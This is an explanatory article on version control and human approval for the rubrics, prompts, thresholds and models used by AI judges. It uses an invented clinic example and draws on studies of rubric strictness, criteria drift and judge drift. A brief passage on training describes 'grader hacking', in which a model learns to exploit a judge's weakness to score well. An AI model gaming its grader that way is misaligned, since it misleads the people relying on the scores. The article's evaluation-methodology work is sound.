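# Version control and human approval for the criteria used by AI judges

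## What an AI judge checks and where its criteria are kept

An AI judge, also called an "LLM-as-a-judge" or "autorater", is a language model that grades the outputs of another AI system against written criteria. Developers use one where an ordinary program cannot tell a good output from a bad one, such as when checking whether a summary is faithful to its source or whether advice to a patient is safe. People can make these judgments, but grading large volumes by hand is slow and expensive. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical answers that Google shows with its search results, used OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 to grade 3,474 answers against 41,180 criteria, with a separate request for each criterion.

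The written criteria form the rubric, a term that comes from marking in schools and universities. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. A holistic rubric yields one overall verdict, an analytic rubric a score for each of several qualities, and an atomic rubric consists of yes/no questions, each of which is a check.

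### A judge for a clinic

Imagine a clinic that runs an assistant, itself a language model, to answer patients' messages. Nobody has time to read every reply, so the clinic sets up an AI judge with a rubric of four checks:

1. Does the reply answer the question the patient asked?
2. Is the reply free of any wrong dose?
3. Does the reply name the warning signs that need urgent care?
4. Does the reply stay within the patient's record?

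A reply must meet all four. The clinic is invented, but its checks resemble real ones. The design rules in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) call for criteria that a judge can answer YES or NO. For safety-critical decisions, they also require one check that a dangerous recommendation is absent. The sample criteria in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) include a correct dosage of 500 mg and an explicit warning against alcohol.

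Suppose a patient whose record lists warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The assistant advises against it because the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding, and tells her to seek urgent care if she vomits blood or passes black stools. The judge receives the task (her message and her record), the reply and the rubric. It answers Yes to all four checks, so the reply passes. If the reply left out the advice about urgent care but was otherwise identical, the judge would answer No to the third check and the reply would fail. The experiments in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used the same protocol. The judge received source material, one output and a rubric, and answered Yes or No to each check. The output passed if every answer was Yes.

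That last step is the aggregation rule, which turns the answers into a verdict. HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written criteria, uses a different rule. It assigns points to each criterion and divides the points a reply earns by the total positive points available. If the clinic gave each of its four checks one point, the reply without warning signs would score 0.75, so the same answers would pass with a threshold of 0.7 and fail with a threshold of 0.8.

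The choice of rule can matter a great deal. Asgari and colleagues applied two rules to the same Yes and No answers from a model-generated rubric for grading security reports. Only 5.6% of the correct reports passed when a report had to meet every check, but 69.4% passed when one No was allowed. The rubric was poor, with many requirements that the task never set, so a careful rubric would probably show a smaller jump.

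The clinic's strict rule is reasonable, because three good answers should not make up for a wrong dose. But it also means that a judge's mistake on any single check fails a good reply. If each of the four checks wrongly fails 5% of good replies, and the mistakes are independent, only about 81% (0.95⁴) of good replies pass. Two rates therefore describe a judge better than one: the share of good outputs that pass ("correct passed") and the share of bad outputs that fail ("flawed caught").

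### The parts of a judge configuration

The rubric is only one of the things that fix a verdict. The full set is the judge configuration.

| Part | In the clinic's judge | Where teams usually keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | The four checks | A text file in the code repository, or a form on an evaluation platform |
| Surrounding prompt | Instructions on how to read a check and in what form to answer | The same places, or the default text of the evaluation software |
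| Examples | A few replies with their correct grades | Inside the prompt |
| Aggregation rule | Pass only if all four answers are Yes | Scoring code in the repository, or a platform setting |
| Threshold | None, unless the clinic moves to points | Beside the aggregation rule |
| Model | A named language model | The name in a configuration file, the model itself on the provider's servers |
| Settings | Randomness, length limit, reasoning effort | A configuration file, or the provider's defaults if nobody sets them |

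The prompt around the rubric can also affect the judge's verdict. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the prompt that HealthBench uses. It includes an exception for criteria containing "such as", "for example" or "including", which lets a response meet the criterion without covering every example. Suppose the clinic's third check read "names warning signs such as vomiting blood, black stools and a severe headache". With the exception in the prompt, a reply that names one of those signs can pass. If somebody deletes the exception, the judge may well start to require all three, even though the rubric's wording hasn't changed.

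The configuration also includes how the checks are sent to the model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes two modes. The judge either takes one criterion at a time or reads the whole rubric at once and returns a verdict on each line. The two modes may give different verdicts. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) concerns this problem, in which the verdict on one criterion can change with the other criteria in the same request, even though the response stays the same. Adding a fifth check to the clinic's rubric could therefore change the verdicts on the first four.

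A judge's thresholds and settings are numbers in a file. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide for developers, includes a sample judge that gives 1 to an exact match with a reference answer, 0.5 to an answer "somewhat similar in meaning" and 0 to anything else. The pass threshold is 0.5. Lowering it to 0.4 would pass every "somewhat similar" answer and raising it to 0.6 would fail them all, with no change to the prompt. Flathers and colleagues changed one setting from HealthBench's original, the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. They lowered it from 0.5 to 0 to make verdicts repeatable, and they reported the change.

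Teams differ in where they keep a judge's criteria. One common place is the code repository, where a software team stores its programs and a record of edits to them. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* includes a sample configuration that points to a rubric in a text file, alongside checks such as "Agent showed empathy for customer's frustration". Another is an evaluation platform, a web service where people edit criteria and view results in a dashboard. OpenAI ran such a platform and scheduled its shutdown for 30 November 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. OpenAI (2026) recommends that customers rebuild their evaluations in Promptfoo, an open-source tool whose configuration file can be kept with the application's code, and warns them to validate any judge they recreate before relying on it.

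The remaining place is the model provider, where the clinic has the least control. The clinic can record the model's name, but the provider runs the model. A dated name such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 ties the judge to one exact version, which developers call pinning. If the name is undated, the provider chooses the version. Pinning works only while the provider keeps that version running. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-4.1, the model HealthBench uses as its grader, to shut down on 14 January 2027.

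### What depends on the verdicts

Before a release, a developer runs the old and new versions of a product on the same inputs and compares how many outputs pass. Anthropic recommends running such automated tests on every change to an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) and on every model upgrade. The clinic uses these verdicts to choose which version of the assistant patients get.

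After release, the judge can keep grading live replies. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which surveyed and interviewed teams that build agents, found that 52% used an AI judge and 74% had people check outputs. All the interviewed teams that had a judge paired it with human review. The judge scored its confidence in each response, experts reviewed the doubtful ones, and the teams also checked a random sample of the rest. Apart from that sample, the judge's scores determine which replies people review. If the clinic's judge wrongly passes replies that lack warning signs, people can catch the mistake only if the random sample includes some of those replies.

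The third use is training. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model produce many outputs, converts the judge's verdicts into a numerical reward, and adjusts the model towards outputs that earn a higher reward, so the trained model's behaviour depends on the verdicts. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), GPT-4o proposed the rubrics, GPT-OSS-120B decided whether each output satisfied them, and the result served as the reward for training smaller models. OpenAI warns in its guide of "grader hacking", in which a model in training learns to exploit a weakness in the judge and so scores well with the judge but badly with human experts.

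Training also tends to call for a different aggregation rule. OpenAI advises a score that rises gradually as answers improve, because an all-or-nothing verdict provides little information for training. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports that the strongest model met every criterion only 40.4% of the time on its 75 test prompts, and five models did so less than 5% of the time, so an all-or-nothing rule would fail most answers. The paper's argument about training relies on the gradations between partly and fully correct responses. A clinic might well apply its four checks with an all-or-nothing rule for release tests and a points score for training. The two judge configurations would then share one rubric file, and an edit to it would affect both.

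### The standard and the rubric

The standard is what the people responsible for the clinic's assistant consider an acceptable reply. The rubric is an attempt to put that standard into words, and it can pass replies they would reject or fail ones they would accept.

The clinic's physicians use the fourth check, "stays within the patient's record", to mean that the assistant must not invent facts about the patient. But a judge that reads it literally could fail the good reply about ibuprofen, because the danger of combining ibuprofen with warfarin is general medical knowledge and isn't in her record. The third check, read literally, can be too lenient. A judge could pass a reply that lists warning signs of a stroke but omits bleeding, because the reply does name warning signs that need urgent care, although no physician would pass it.

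Gaps like these occur in real evaluations. In the security task that Asgari and colleagues built, correct reports failed under model-generated rubrics because they omitted advice on how to fix a problem, which the task had never requested. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark named CORE-Bench, partly because the grading rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", a level of precision nobody had meant to require. After fixes to the grading and the tasks, and with a less restrictive setup for the model, the score was 95%. Several changes were made together, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the grading fixes.

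Concrete wording narrows the gap. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* tells the writer of a check to use "correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL" instead of "mentions the creatinine value" (creatinine is a blood value that indicates kidney function). Some words are harder to make concrete. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), which compares AI judges with clinicians on the completeness of medical chatbot replies, uses a separate prompt just to turn "completeness" into a checklist. The standard can also change, because people revise their idea of a good output as they read more outputs. Researchers call this criteria drift.

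The same distinction applies when the judge model changes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats the judge as an instrument, so swapping the model changes the instrument but can leave the standard unchanged. When a provider retires a model, the clinic's physicians still want the same things from a reply.

### Versions and approval

Version control keeps every state of a file under its own identifier, so that anyone can retrieve an old state and compare it line by line with a newer one. Each entry records the author, the date and, if the author gives one, a reason. Programmers have worked this way for decades. For the clinic, an entry might show that on 3 March a developer changed the third check from "names the warning signs" to "names at least one warning sign" and gave the reason "too many replies failing". Without the entry, this would be a silent change, meaning that people at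 the clinic would see only a higher pass rate in March and might credit the assistant for it.

Flathers and colleagues provide an example of a versioned rubric, though theirs sorted conversations by topic rather than grading replies. The rubric is labeled v0.1, and its rule is that any change to the criteria for including or excluding a conversation raises the version number and requires a fresh pass over the material. For the grading itself, they published the model versions, settings and prompts, along with a hash of the prompt template. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text, and it changes if even one character of the text changes.

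Other people can rebuild a judge from records this complete. Flathers and colleagues repeated OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4.1 on the harder part of HealthBench, using the original temperature of 0.5, and got a score of 0.157, compared with the published 0.16. *Does the Citation Matter?* also reused HealthBench's prompt and settings. Its judge's agreement with physicians' grades was 0.707, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with the 0.709 OpenAI had reported.

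Approval is a separate step in which a named person accepts a change before it takes effect. Software teams usually do this through a pull request, a proposed edit that colleagues can read and discuss before it joins the main copy. Anthropic encourages product managers and salespeople to contribute new test tasks as pull requests. The person who accepts an edit need not have written it, or even know who or what did. Flathers and colleagues had a language model help draft their screening rubric, then set, reviewed and finalised the criteria themselves.

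A version history alone would have recorded the clinic developer's weaker check in March but not stopped it, and the judge would have applied it that afternoon. With an approval step, the edit first goes to a domain expert, someone qualified in the subject, who in this case is the clinic's lead physician. She compares the two wordings and rejects the new one because patients on warfarin need to know about vomiting blood as well as black stools.

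## What makes a change to the criteria silent

Suppose the clinic has no approval step, and the weaker third check, "names at least one warning sign", takes effect on 3 March. The clinic's medical director follows the assistant on a dashboard, where she sees the pass rate rise from 81% in February to 88% in March. The dashboard doesn't show the edit, so she concludes that the assistant has improved.

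The March edit was a silent change. A change is silent when it alters what passes or fails, nobody tells the people relying on the scores, and those people cannot see it in the scores. It alters what passes or fails if at least one output would get a different verdict after the change than before. The developer could establish this by grading the same replies with the old check and the new one. The director could not, because a pass rate of 88% looks the same whether the replies improved or the check became easier. The same change can therefore be silent for some people and not others, as this one was for the director but not for the developer who made it.

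An announced revision may contain the same edit as a silent one, but readers learn what changed and when the change took effect, along with the first scores it affects. Flathers and colleagues reported that they had lowered HealthBench's temperature setting, so anyone who compares their scores with OpenAI's can account for the difference.

Verdicts can also vary when nobody has changed anything. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on the same material, with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. The steadiest judge changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, and the least steady changed nearly 10%. The changes fell on close calls and largely cancelled out for the study's main judge, which put the same models at the top in all ten runs. Two noisier judges reshuffled their top three or top five in roughly half of the comparisons between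 runs.

Random variation like this has no lasting direction, which helps distinguish it from a change in the criteria. Say the clinic grades 1,000 replies a month, and 50 of them are such close calls that each passes half the time. Grading the same 1,000 replies twice would typically move the pass rate by about half a percentage point. Different patients write in each month, which adds another point or two. A rise of seven points is well outside that range, so the director can rule out chance, but she still doesn't know whether the assistant or the judge changed. Checking too often also raises the risk of a false alarm. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeated an ordinary significance test after every new score and got a false alarm in 75% of simulated runs in which nothing had changed.

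Criteria drift is different because it happens in people. After reading 200 replies, a physician may look for different things in a reply than she did at the start. Her change of mind doesn't affect the AI judge's verdicts until somebody edits the rubric.

### Six routes

The most familiar way to change criteria silently is to edit a check. Walker, in *Your eval criteria are code. Version them like code*, describes a team that used a judge to grade answers for "completeness". Over about three months, three engineers edited the judge's prompt, each to stop a particular false positive. Together, the edits made the judge stricter on answers with several parts and looser on follow-ups, which none of the engineers had agreed to. The judge's agreement with human labels fell from about 0.70 to 0.55 on kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. These are the team's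 own figures, and Walker doesn't say how many outputs they are based on.

Changing a threshold or aggregation rule can change verdicts without changing any of the checks. Asgari and colleagues had a judge score security reports from 1 to 5. Of the reports that had missed a finding, 95.8% passed with a threshold of 3, 58.3% with a threshold of 4 and none with a threshold of 5. The aggregation rule can matter more than the wording of the checks. With their poor security rubric, allowing a single No let far more correct reports pass, whereas three rounds of rewording by a model did not change the share that passed.

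The code that reads the judge's answers can also change the criteria silently. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), pairs of judges debated which of two answers was better. If the software couldn't read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. The researchers kept no log of these failures, so they couldn't tell how much of the large effect they measured came from the debate.

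Changing the examples in a judge's prompt can change its scores even when every instruction stays the same. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) tested methods that only choose examples and insert them into the prompt. With the open-weight model Gemma 4 as the judge, one such method cut the error against human scores by a median of 39% on one type of test data. That was an improvement, but the scores from before and after still come from two different judges. The judge also changes when a provider replaces the model behind an undated name, even though nobody at the clinic has edited anything.

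The clinic can also change which replies it grades. Wochinger (2026) explains in *Manage evaluators with the stable API* that the evaluation platform Langfuse uses evaluators to define how outputs are scored and separate rules to define which outputs they grade, so somebody can narrow the selection without opening the rubric. Suppose 300 of the clinic's 1,000 monthly replies concern medicines and 60% of those pass, while 95% of the other 700 pass. The overall pass rate is 84.5%. If a new filter skips half of the replies about medicines, the rate rises to 88.8%, even though every reply that is still graded gets the same verdict as before.

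In the remaining case, the standard changes but the rubric's text does not. Suppose a patient on warfarin falls, hits her head and bleeds into the brain. The clinic's physicians agree that replies to patients on blood thinners must now mention head injuries, but nobody updates the rubric. The judge keeps passing replies that the physicians would reject. Kleinkop and colleagues call a fixed judge's loss of agreement with the intended policy "judge drift", and they name changed policies and changed cases among its causes.

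Under a strict reading of the definition, a narrower selection and a moved standard are borderline cases, because every output would still get the same verdict as before. They belong with the other changes because they mislead the reader in the same way. They are also harder to detect. Regrading a fixed set of old replies can reveal an edited check, a new threshold, different examples or a different model. It gives no information about new replies that a filter skips, and it reveals a moved standard only if the physicians also regrade the set.

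### How people's criteria change while they grade

The best-known evidence that standards move in this way comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024). The paper presents EvalGen, a tool for writing automatic checks of a language model's outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria based on the user's prompt, which the user can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as code or as a prompt for an AI judge. While these run, the user marks outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that agrees best with those marks. It then shows what share of the bad outputs the chosen checks catch and what share of the good ones they wrongly fail.

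The researchers first compared EvalGen with an earlier tool that works without human input. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad ones, while the older tool's nine checks caught 49%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. On 84 outputs based on calls between doctors and patients, the two tools tied.

They then watched nine practitioners with experience building products with language models use EvalGen. The model under test had to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. Participants had up to 40 minutes to put together a set of checks while thinking aloud.

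Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two of them had a criterion that the extracted entities were proper nouns. At first they rejected any output with even one exception, but after seeing more outputs, both wanted to accept those in which most of the entities were proper nouns. The criterion's wording allowed either reading, so their standard could change without an edit. One of the two also admitted to marking outputs as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks.

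People can also mean different things by the same criterion. All the participants had a criterion against hashtags, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another was happy for it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both of them the same check, which looked for the hashtag character and so suited only the second.

Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but form the criteria by grading. They conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging some outputs. Their study had nine participants in short sessions, which is enough to show that this happens, but not how common it is or how long it lasts. Most participants also worked on a task that the researchers had supplied, so they may have started with looser standards than a physician would apply to advice about warfarin. The researchers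 doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to whatever the model produced. They compare this to courts of law, where new cases keep arriving and the criteria never fully settle. The comparison is plausible, but they didn't test it, and it leaves open whether the later criteria are better or only fit the outputs that people happened to see.

### Three hard cases

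Suppose the clinic's second check contains a typo, "free of any wrong does", and a developer corrects it to "dose". She regrades last month's 1,000 replies, and one verdict changes from pass to fail. Has she changed the criteria?

She can't tell from one changed verdict whether the correction changed what passes. A reply that passes in nine runs out of ten will get different verdicts in two single runs 18% of the time, even if nobody edits anything. She has to grade that reply repeatedly with both spellings. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict of 50 runs. If the reply nearly always passed before and nearly always fails now, the correction did change what passes. The physicians' standard hasn't changed, and the judge probably now reads the check as they meant it, but the scores before and after the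 correction still differ for a reason unrelated to the assistant.

Edits that don't change the meaning of the criteria still need to be recorded, because AI judges don't reliably ignore them. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of a rubric's levels, kept the description of each level, and converted the resulting scores back to the original scale. The scores still differed by more than the judges' ordinary noise. One line in the notes that accompany the scores is enough for a typo correction, without a meeting to discuss it.

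Suppose someone changes "names the warning signs" to "says when to seek care". The new wording is more lenient, though it looks like plainer English for the same thing. The good reply about ibuprofen passes under both wordings, because it tells the patient to seek urgent care if she vomits blood or passes black stools. But a reply that says only "see a doctor if the knee gets worse" passes under the new wording, even though it doesn't warn her about bleeding. A developer who tries the new check only on good replies will see no verdict change. The difference shows only in how many flawed replies the check catches, and only if the test set includes flawed replies of this kind. The edit may be correct, if the physicians wanted a more lenient check, but it is still silent until the director hears of it.

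In the third case, the code repository records the edit with an author, a date and a reason, but the change is silent for the medical director because she never opens the repository. Walker's team also had a complete history of its prompt, yet nobody could say what "completeness" was now supposed to mean, because a list of changes to prompt text doesn't read as a definition. A log lets a developer reconstruct what happened, but to warn the director, somebody has to put a notice where she reads the scores, such as a mark on the chart at 3 March.

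### A test with frozen examples

To decide which edits matter, Walker proposes that the team freeze four examples for each criterion, two that should pass and two that should fail, and grade them again after every edit to the judge's prompt. If an edit changes the grade of a frozen example, it has redefined the criterion, and the team reviews it as such.

The test takes little effort, and it could catch the softened check if one of the frozen fails were a reply like "see a doctor if the knee gets worse". But Walker's post gives no figures from after the team adopted the test. The fall in agreement it reports happened earlier.

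Noise or a corrected typo can flip a verdict, so a flip doesn't establish that somebody redefined the criterion. The absence of a flip is even weaker evidence that the criterion stayed the same. If an edit changes the verdict on 3% of replies, four replies drawn at random will miss it 89% of the time, and the clinic would need about 100 to have a 95% chance of catching it. Carefully chosen borderline examples should catch more, but mainly changes that somebody foresaw.

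Judges may also be too unresponsive for the test to work well. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested how seven judges respond to edits. They scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when an edit preserved the relevant meaning, but 0.319 for changing it when a small edit changed that meaning. If judges respond as weakly to changes in the meaning of a rubric, they can give a frozen example the same verdict after the criterion has changed. A team would do better to treat a changed verdict as a reason to examine the edit than as proof of what the edit did.

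### The argument for control

Verdicts depend on the criteria, which is the first reason to control changes to them. A threshold alone cut the pass rate of incomplete security reports from 95.8% to zero, with the judge and the reports unchanged.

A second premise is that readers assume the criteria are fixed. Li describes the usual arrangement, in which a judge scores a product's outputs, a dashboard tracks the average, and a team gets an alert when it falls. The alert is useful only if the judge stays the same. Ayyagari makes a similar point about published rankings of models and adds that papers rarely state the assumption. Neither surveyed readers, so the premise rests on how people use the scores. I think that evidence is enough in the director's case, because comparing March with February makes little sense unless the criteria were the same in both months.

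The third premise is that readers can't distinguish an unrecorded change in the judge from a change in the system it grades. Yang and colleagues list what may cause scores to shift after somebody replaces a judge. The new judge may be more capable, have different biases or fail on a different part of the data, or the surrounding software may read and combine its answers differently. Accuracy alone doesn't show which cause is responsible.

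Li's experiments qualify this premise by showing that a team can make the distinction if it prepares. The method uses an anchor set of outputs with fixed human labels, which the current judge regrades at regular intervals. Changes to the product can't affect these outputs, so a lasting shift in their scores points to the judge. To test this, Li gave the same model a stricter prompt, including the instruction "when torn, choose the lower", and average scores fell on eight of nine criteria. With 200 anchors, one regraded for every five new items, the method identified the judge change in 110 of 120 simulated runs on one dataset and in all 120 on another. In half of those runs the product had also become worse, so finding that the judge changed doesn't rule out a decline in the product.

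With only 50 anchors, graded a quarter as often, the method wrongly attributed an artificial change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 runs. Even a good anchor set shows only that the judge changed, so a record of edits is still needed to find out which one was responsible and why someone made it.

If the premises hold, a team should record changes to the criteria and tell readers about them. Requiring someone to approve each change first is justified only if, in addition, some edits make the judge worse and a reviewer would catch enough of them to be worth the delay.

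### Freezing and revising

The main objection to controlling changes is that it ends up preventing them. A team knows least about its outputs when it writes its first rubric, and if Shankar and colleagues are right, it can't write a complete rubric until it has graded some outputs. Freezing the first rubric preserves its mistakes, so the scores remain comparable from month to month but measure the wrong thing.

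Criteria that suit today's cases may also fit later ones poorly. Kleinkop and colleagues had judges score 500 turns of online-shopping conversations and revised the judges' prompts at intervals to bring their scores closer to human scores. After turn 214, they abruptly changed the mix of high-scoring and low-scoring turns. On one type of test data, a method that rewrote only the rubric had a median error 58% below the original prompt's just before the change and 12% above it just afterwards. After further revisions, it ended 25% below.

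This result counts against freezing a rubric that a team has fitted to old cases. It is also a warning about revision, because the original prompt held up better after the switch than the rubric that had been revised several times. The researchers suspect that the revised rubrics had become too specialised, though their experiments don't establish this. The researchers also supplied human scores immediately and for every turn, which a clinic could not expect.

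Control allows changes but requires that each one be recorded and decided on. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* describes a study run this way. The researchers fixed their plans in six stages, each before any judge had produced output for that stage. They later made 17 amendments and documented each one before seeing the results it affected. Asgari and colleagues similarly look for ways to decide which rubric edits to accept, and contrast this with freezing the whole rubric. At the clinic, the physicians could revise the third check whenever their reading of replies gave them reason to, as long as somebody decided on each revision and the director heard about it.

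Human approval works only if decisions come quickly. If the lead physician takes six weeks to look at an edit, developers will stop proposing edits, which freezes the criteria in practice, or they will find a way around her. Recording an edit also doesn't make old and new scores comparable. If the third check becomes stricter on 1 May, the pass rates for April and May measure different things. To see a trend, the clinic has to grade April's replies again with the new check, as teachers regrade earlier work when they adjust a rubric partway through marking.

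## How far a reworded rubric moves the verdicts

When the clinic regrades April's replies with a stricter third check, the pass rate could fall by one point or by fifty. Asgari and colleagues measured how wide this range can be by keeping the outputs fixed and separately varying the rubric's content, its layout and the judge model.

### Security reports with planted flaws

The researchers invented 12 cloud-computing setups, each with a configuration inventory, and planted two security problems in each. In one setup, anyone on the internet can read a folder of payroll files, and logging is off, so nobody can find out who has opened them. For each setup, the researchers prepared six short reports of the kind an AI agent might write after an inspection. Two were correct, and the other four each had one flaw: a missed problem, an invented problem, a real problem placed on the wrong resource,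 or an exaggerated consequence. This gave 24 correct and 48 flawed reports, and the researchers knew the right verdict on each in advance.

The hand-written rubric had six checks per setup. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a second rubric from the inventories alone, with twelve checks per setup. A report had to meet every check to pass. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, rejected all the flawed reports under both rubrics, but it passed 95.8% of the correct reports under the hand-written rubric and 4.2% under the generated one.

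The generated checks were stricter because they included requirements that weren't in the task. One tested whether the report recommended closing public access to the payroll folder. Nearly every generated check that failed a correct report had this fault.

Layout made little difference. When the researchers joined the checks into one paragraph and asked for a single verdict, 97.9% of correct reports passed with the hand-written content and 4.2% with the generated content. When the judge scored each check from 1 to 5 and a report needed at least 4 on all of them, the figures were 95.8% and 8.3%. Replacing Sonnet with the smaller Claude Haiku or the larger Opus also changed little. Between 95.8% and 100% of correct reports passed the hand-written checklist, and between 0% and 4.2% passed the generated one. With only 24 correct reports, each report accounts for about four percentage points,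 so most of the differences between layouts or models are too small to interpret.

The gap between 4% and 96% is larger than most edits would produce. The two rubrics were written separately, and whoever wrote the checks by hand knew which problems had been planted, so 96% isn't a fair estimate of what people usually achieve. Still, one added line can produce much of that gap. Neither correct report on the payroll folder recommends closing public access, so adding a check for that recommendation to the hand-written rubric should fail both.

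Adding checks for things the task required did no harm. The judge caught 52.1% of flawed reports with two of the hand-written checks, 74.0% with four and 100% with all six, while the share of correct reports that passed stayed at 95.8%. When asked only for a pass or fail, with no checks, all three judges passed every correct report, but they also passed most reports that had missed a problem. Sonnet passed all of those, Haiku 83.3% and Opus 75.0%.

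The choice of judge model did matter under one vague rubric, which asked for scores from 1 to 5 on groundedness, completeness and actionability. When a report needed a 5 on each to pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. The rubric didn't define what earned a 5, so the result depended on how readily each model gave the top score. All three judges are Claude models, so these results don't show how a judge from another company would compare.

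### What each added check costs

If the clinic's four checks are independent and each wrongly fails 5% of good replies, about 81% of good replies (0.95⁴) pass all four. Adding six more checks with the same error rate lowers the share that pass every check to about 60% (0.95¹⁰), even though the original four have not changed.

Nobody would notice the problem by looking at the checks one at a time. If the lead physician tries a new check on 20 good replies, a check that wrongly fails 5% of good replies will fail one of the 20 on average, and none about 36% of the time. For ten checks together to pass 95% of good replies, each could wrongly fail only about 0.5%.

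The product of the checks' pass rates is only an approximation, because the same few replies can fail several checks, which makes the overall pass rate higher than the product. In the security task, the product was within 2 points of the observed rate for 12 versions of the rubric. That may be an easy test, since a check that demands remediation advice tends to fail every correct report on a setup, in which case overlap makes no difference.

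Adding a check might also change the judge's answers to the existing checks, a problem that *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* addresses. Asgari and colleagues found little of this effect. Moving a check into a longer or shorter list changed 2.1% to 3.5% of answers, and running the same rubric twice changed up to 3.2%.

### Results on human-labelled data

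The researchers invented the security task and its labels, so they repeated the experiment on two public datasets labelled by people. RAGTruth contains AI-written answers and news summaries in which annotators marked statements that the source doesn't support (hallucinations). The researchers used 160 of these responses, half of them faithful to the source. They also used 146 summaries of conversations and meetings from SummEdits, half of them consistent with the original. For each dataset, Opus wrote ten general checks in order of importance, and Sonnet graded with the first three, the first six or all ten.

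| Rubric | RAGTruth: faithful passed | RAGTruth: hallucinated caught | SummEdits: consistent passed | SummEdits: inconsistent caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks, one verdict | 80.6% | 88.1% | 91.1% | 76.0% |
| 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% | 86.3% | 77.4% |
| 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% | 76.7% | 83.6% |

On SummEdits, each longer version of the rubric caught a few more bad summaries but wrongly failed a few more good ones, a trade some teams would accept. On RAGTruth, lengthening the rubric from three checks to ten raised the share of unfaithful responses caught by 2.5 points and lowered the share of faithful responses passed by 36 points.

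Much of the loss came from a few checks. One barred conclusions and causal links that the source didn't directly support, and it failed 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers to questions, depending on the run. One of these answers said that the software company Oracle had two chief executives because its founder had stepped down. The source passages said that he had left the post and named two successors, so the annotators accepted the answer. Answering a question from several passages nearly always requires a small inference like this one.

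The checks also tended to make mistakes on the same answers. The three strictest checks failed roughly 54%, 40% and 31% of the faithful answers. If those failures were independent, only about 19% of the answers would pass all three, but 33.8% passed all ten checks.

Layout mattered here, unlike in the security task. When the judge read the same ten checks as one paragraph, 75.0% of faithful responses passed instead of 41.2%. Asgari and colleagues attribute this to the aggregation rule. A judge that gives one overall verdict can overlook a borderline inference, which is impossible under a rule that requires a Yes on every check. This explanation fits the large jump in the share of correct responses that passed when they allowed a single No under the generated security rubric. A developer at the clinic who combined the four checks into a paragraph would therefore be replacing the aggregation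 rule, even if the wording of the checks stayed the same.

### How accuracy hides a strict rubric

Teams often test a judge by taking good outputs and planting defects in them, so most of the test items are flawed. Accuracy, the share of all items that get the right verdict, then says little about how the judge treats good outputs. It is a weighted average:

accuracy = (share of good items × correct passed) + (share of flawed items × flawed caught)

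In a larger set of 108 security reports, a generated rubric with about eight checks per setup passed 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. If 90% of the test items are flawed, its accuracy is 0.1 × 5.6% + 0.9 × 98.6%, or about 89%. If half are flawed, its accuracy is 52%, slightly better than chance.

The hand-written rubric passed 97.2% of the correct reports in this set and caught 83.3% of the flawed ones. It caught fewer than before because the set included omissions that its author hadn't foreseen. By the same formula, its accuracy is about 90% on a balanced set but 85% on a set that is 90% flawed. On the mostly flawed set, the rubric that fails nearly every correct report has higher accuracy. A rubric that failed every report would score higher still, at 90%.

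The clinic could run into this when it compares an old rubric with a new one. If its test set has 10 good replies and 90 bad ones, an edit that catches nine more bad replies but wrongly fails eight more good ones raises accuracy by one point, even though the share of good replies that pass falls by 80 points. Reporting that share separately would reveal the drop.

### Edits to the judge's prompt

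Changing the instructions around the checks can change scores as much as changing the checks themselves. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Zhu used ChatGPT to grade the same eight stored outputs from Google's Gemini with three successive versions of a judge's prompt. The mean score out of 10 was 0.0 with the first version, 8.0 with the second and 10.0 with the third. ChatGPT marked all eight outputs as lacking a required three-part structure under the first version, and none under the other two.

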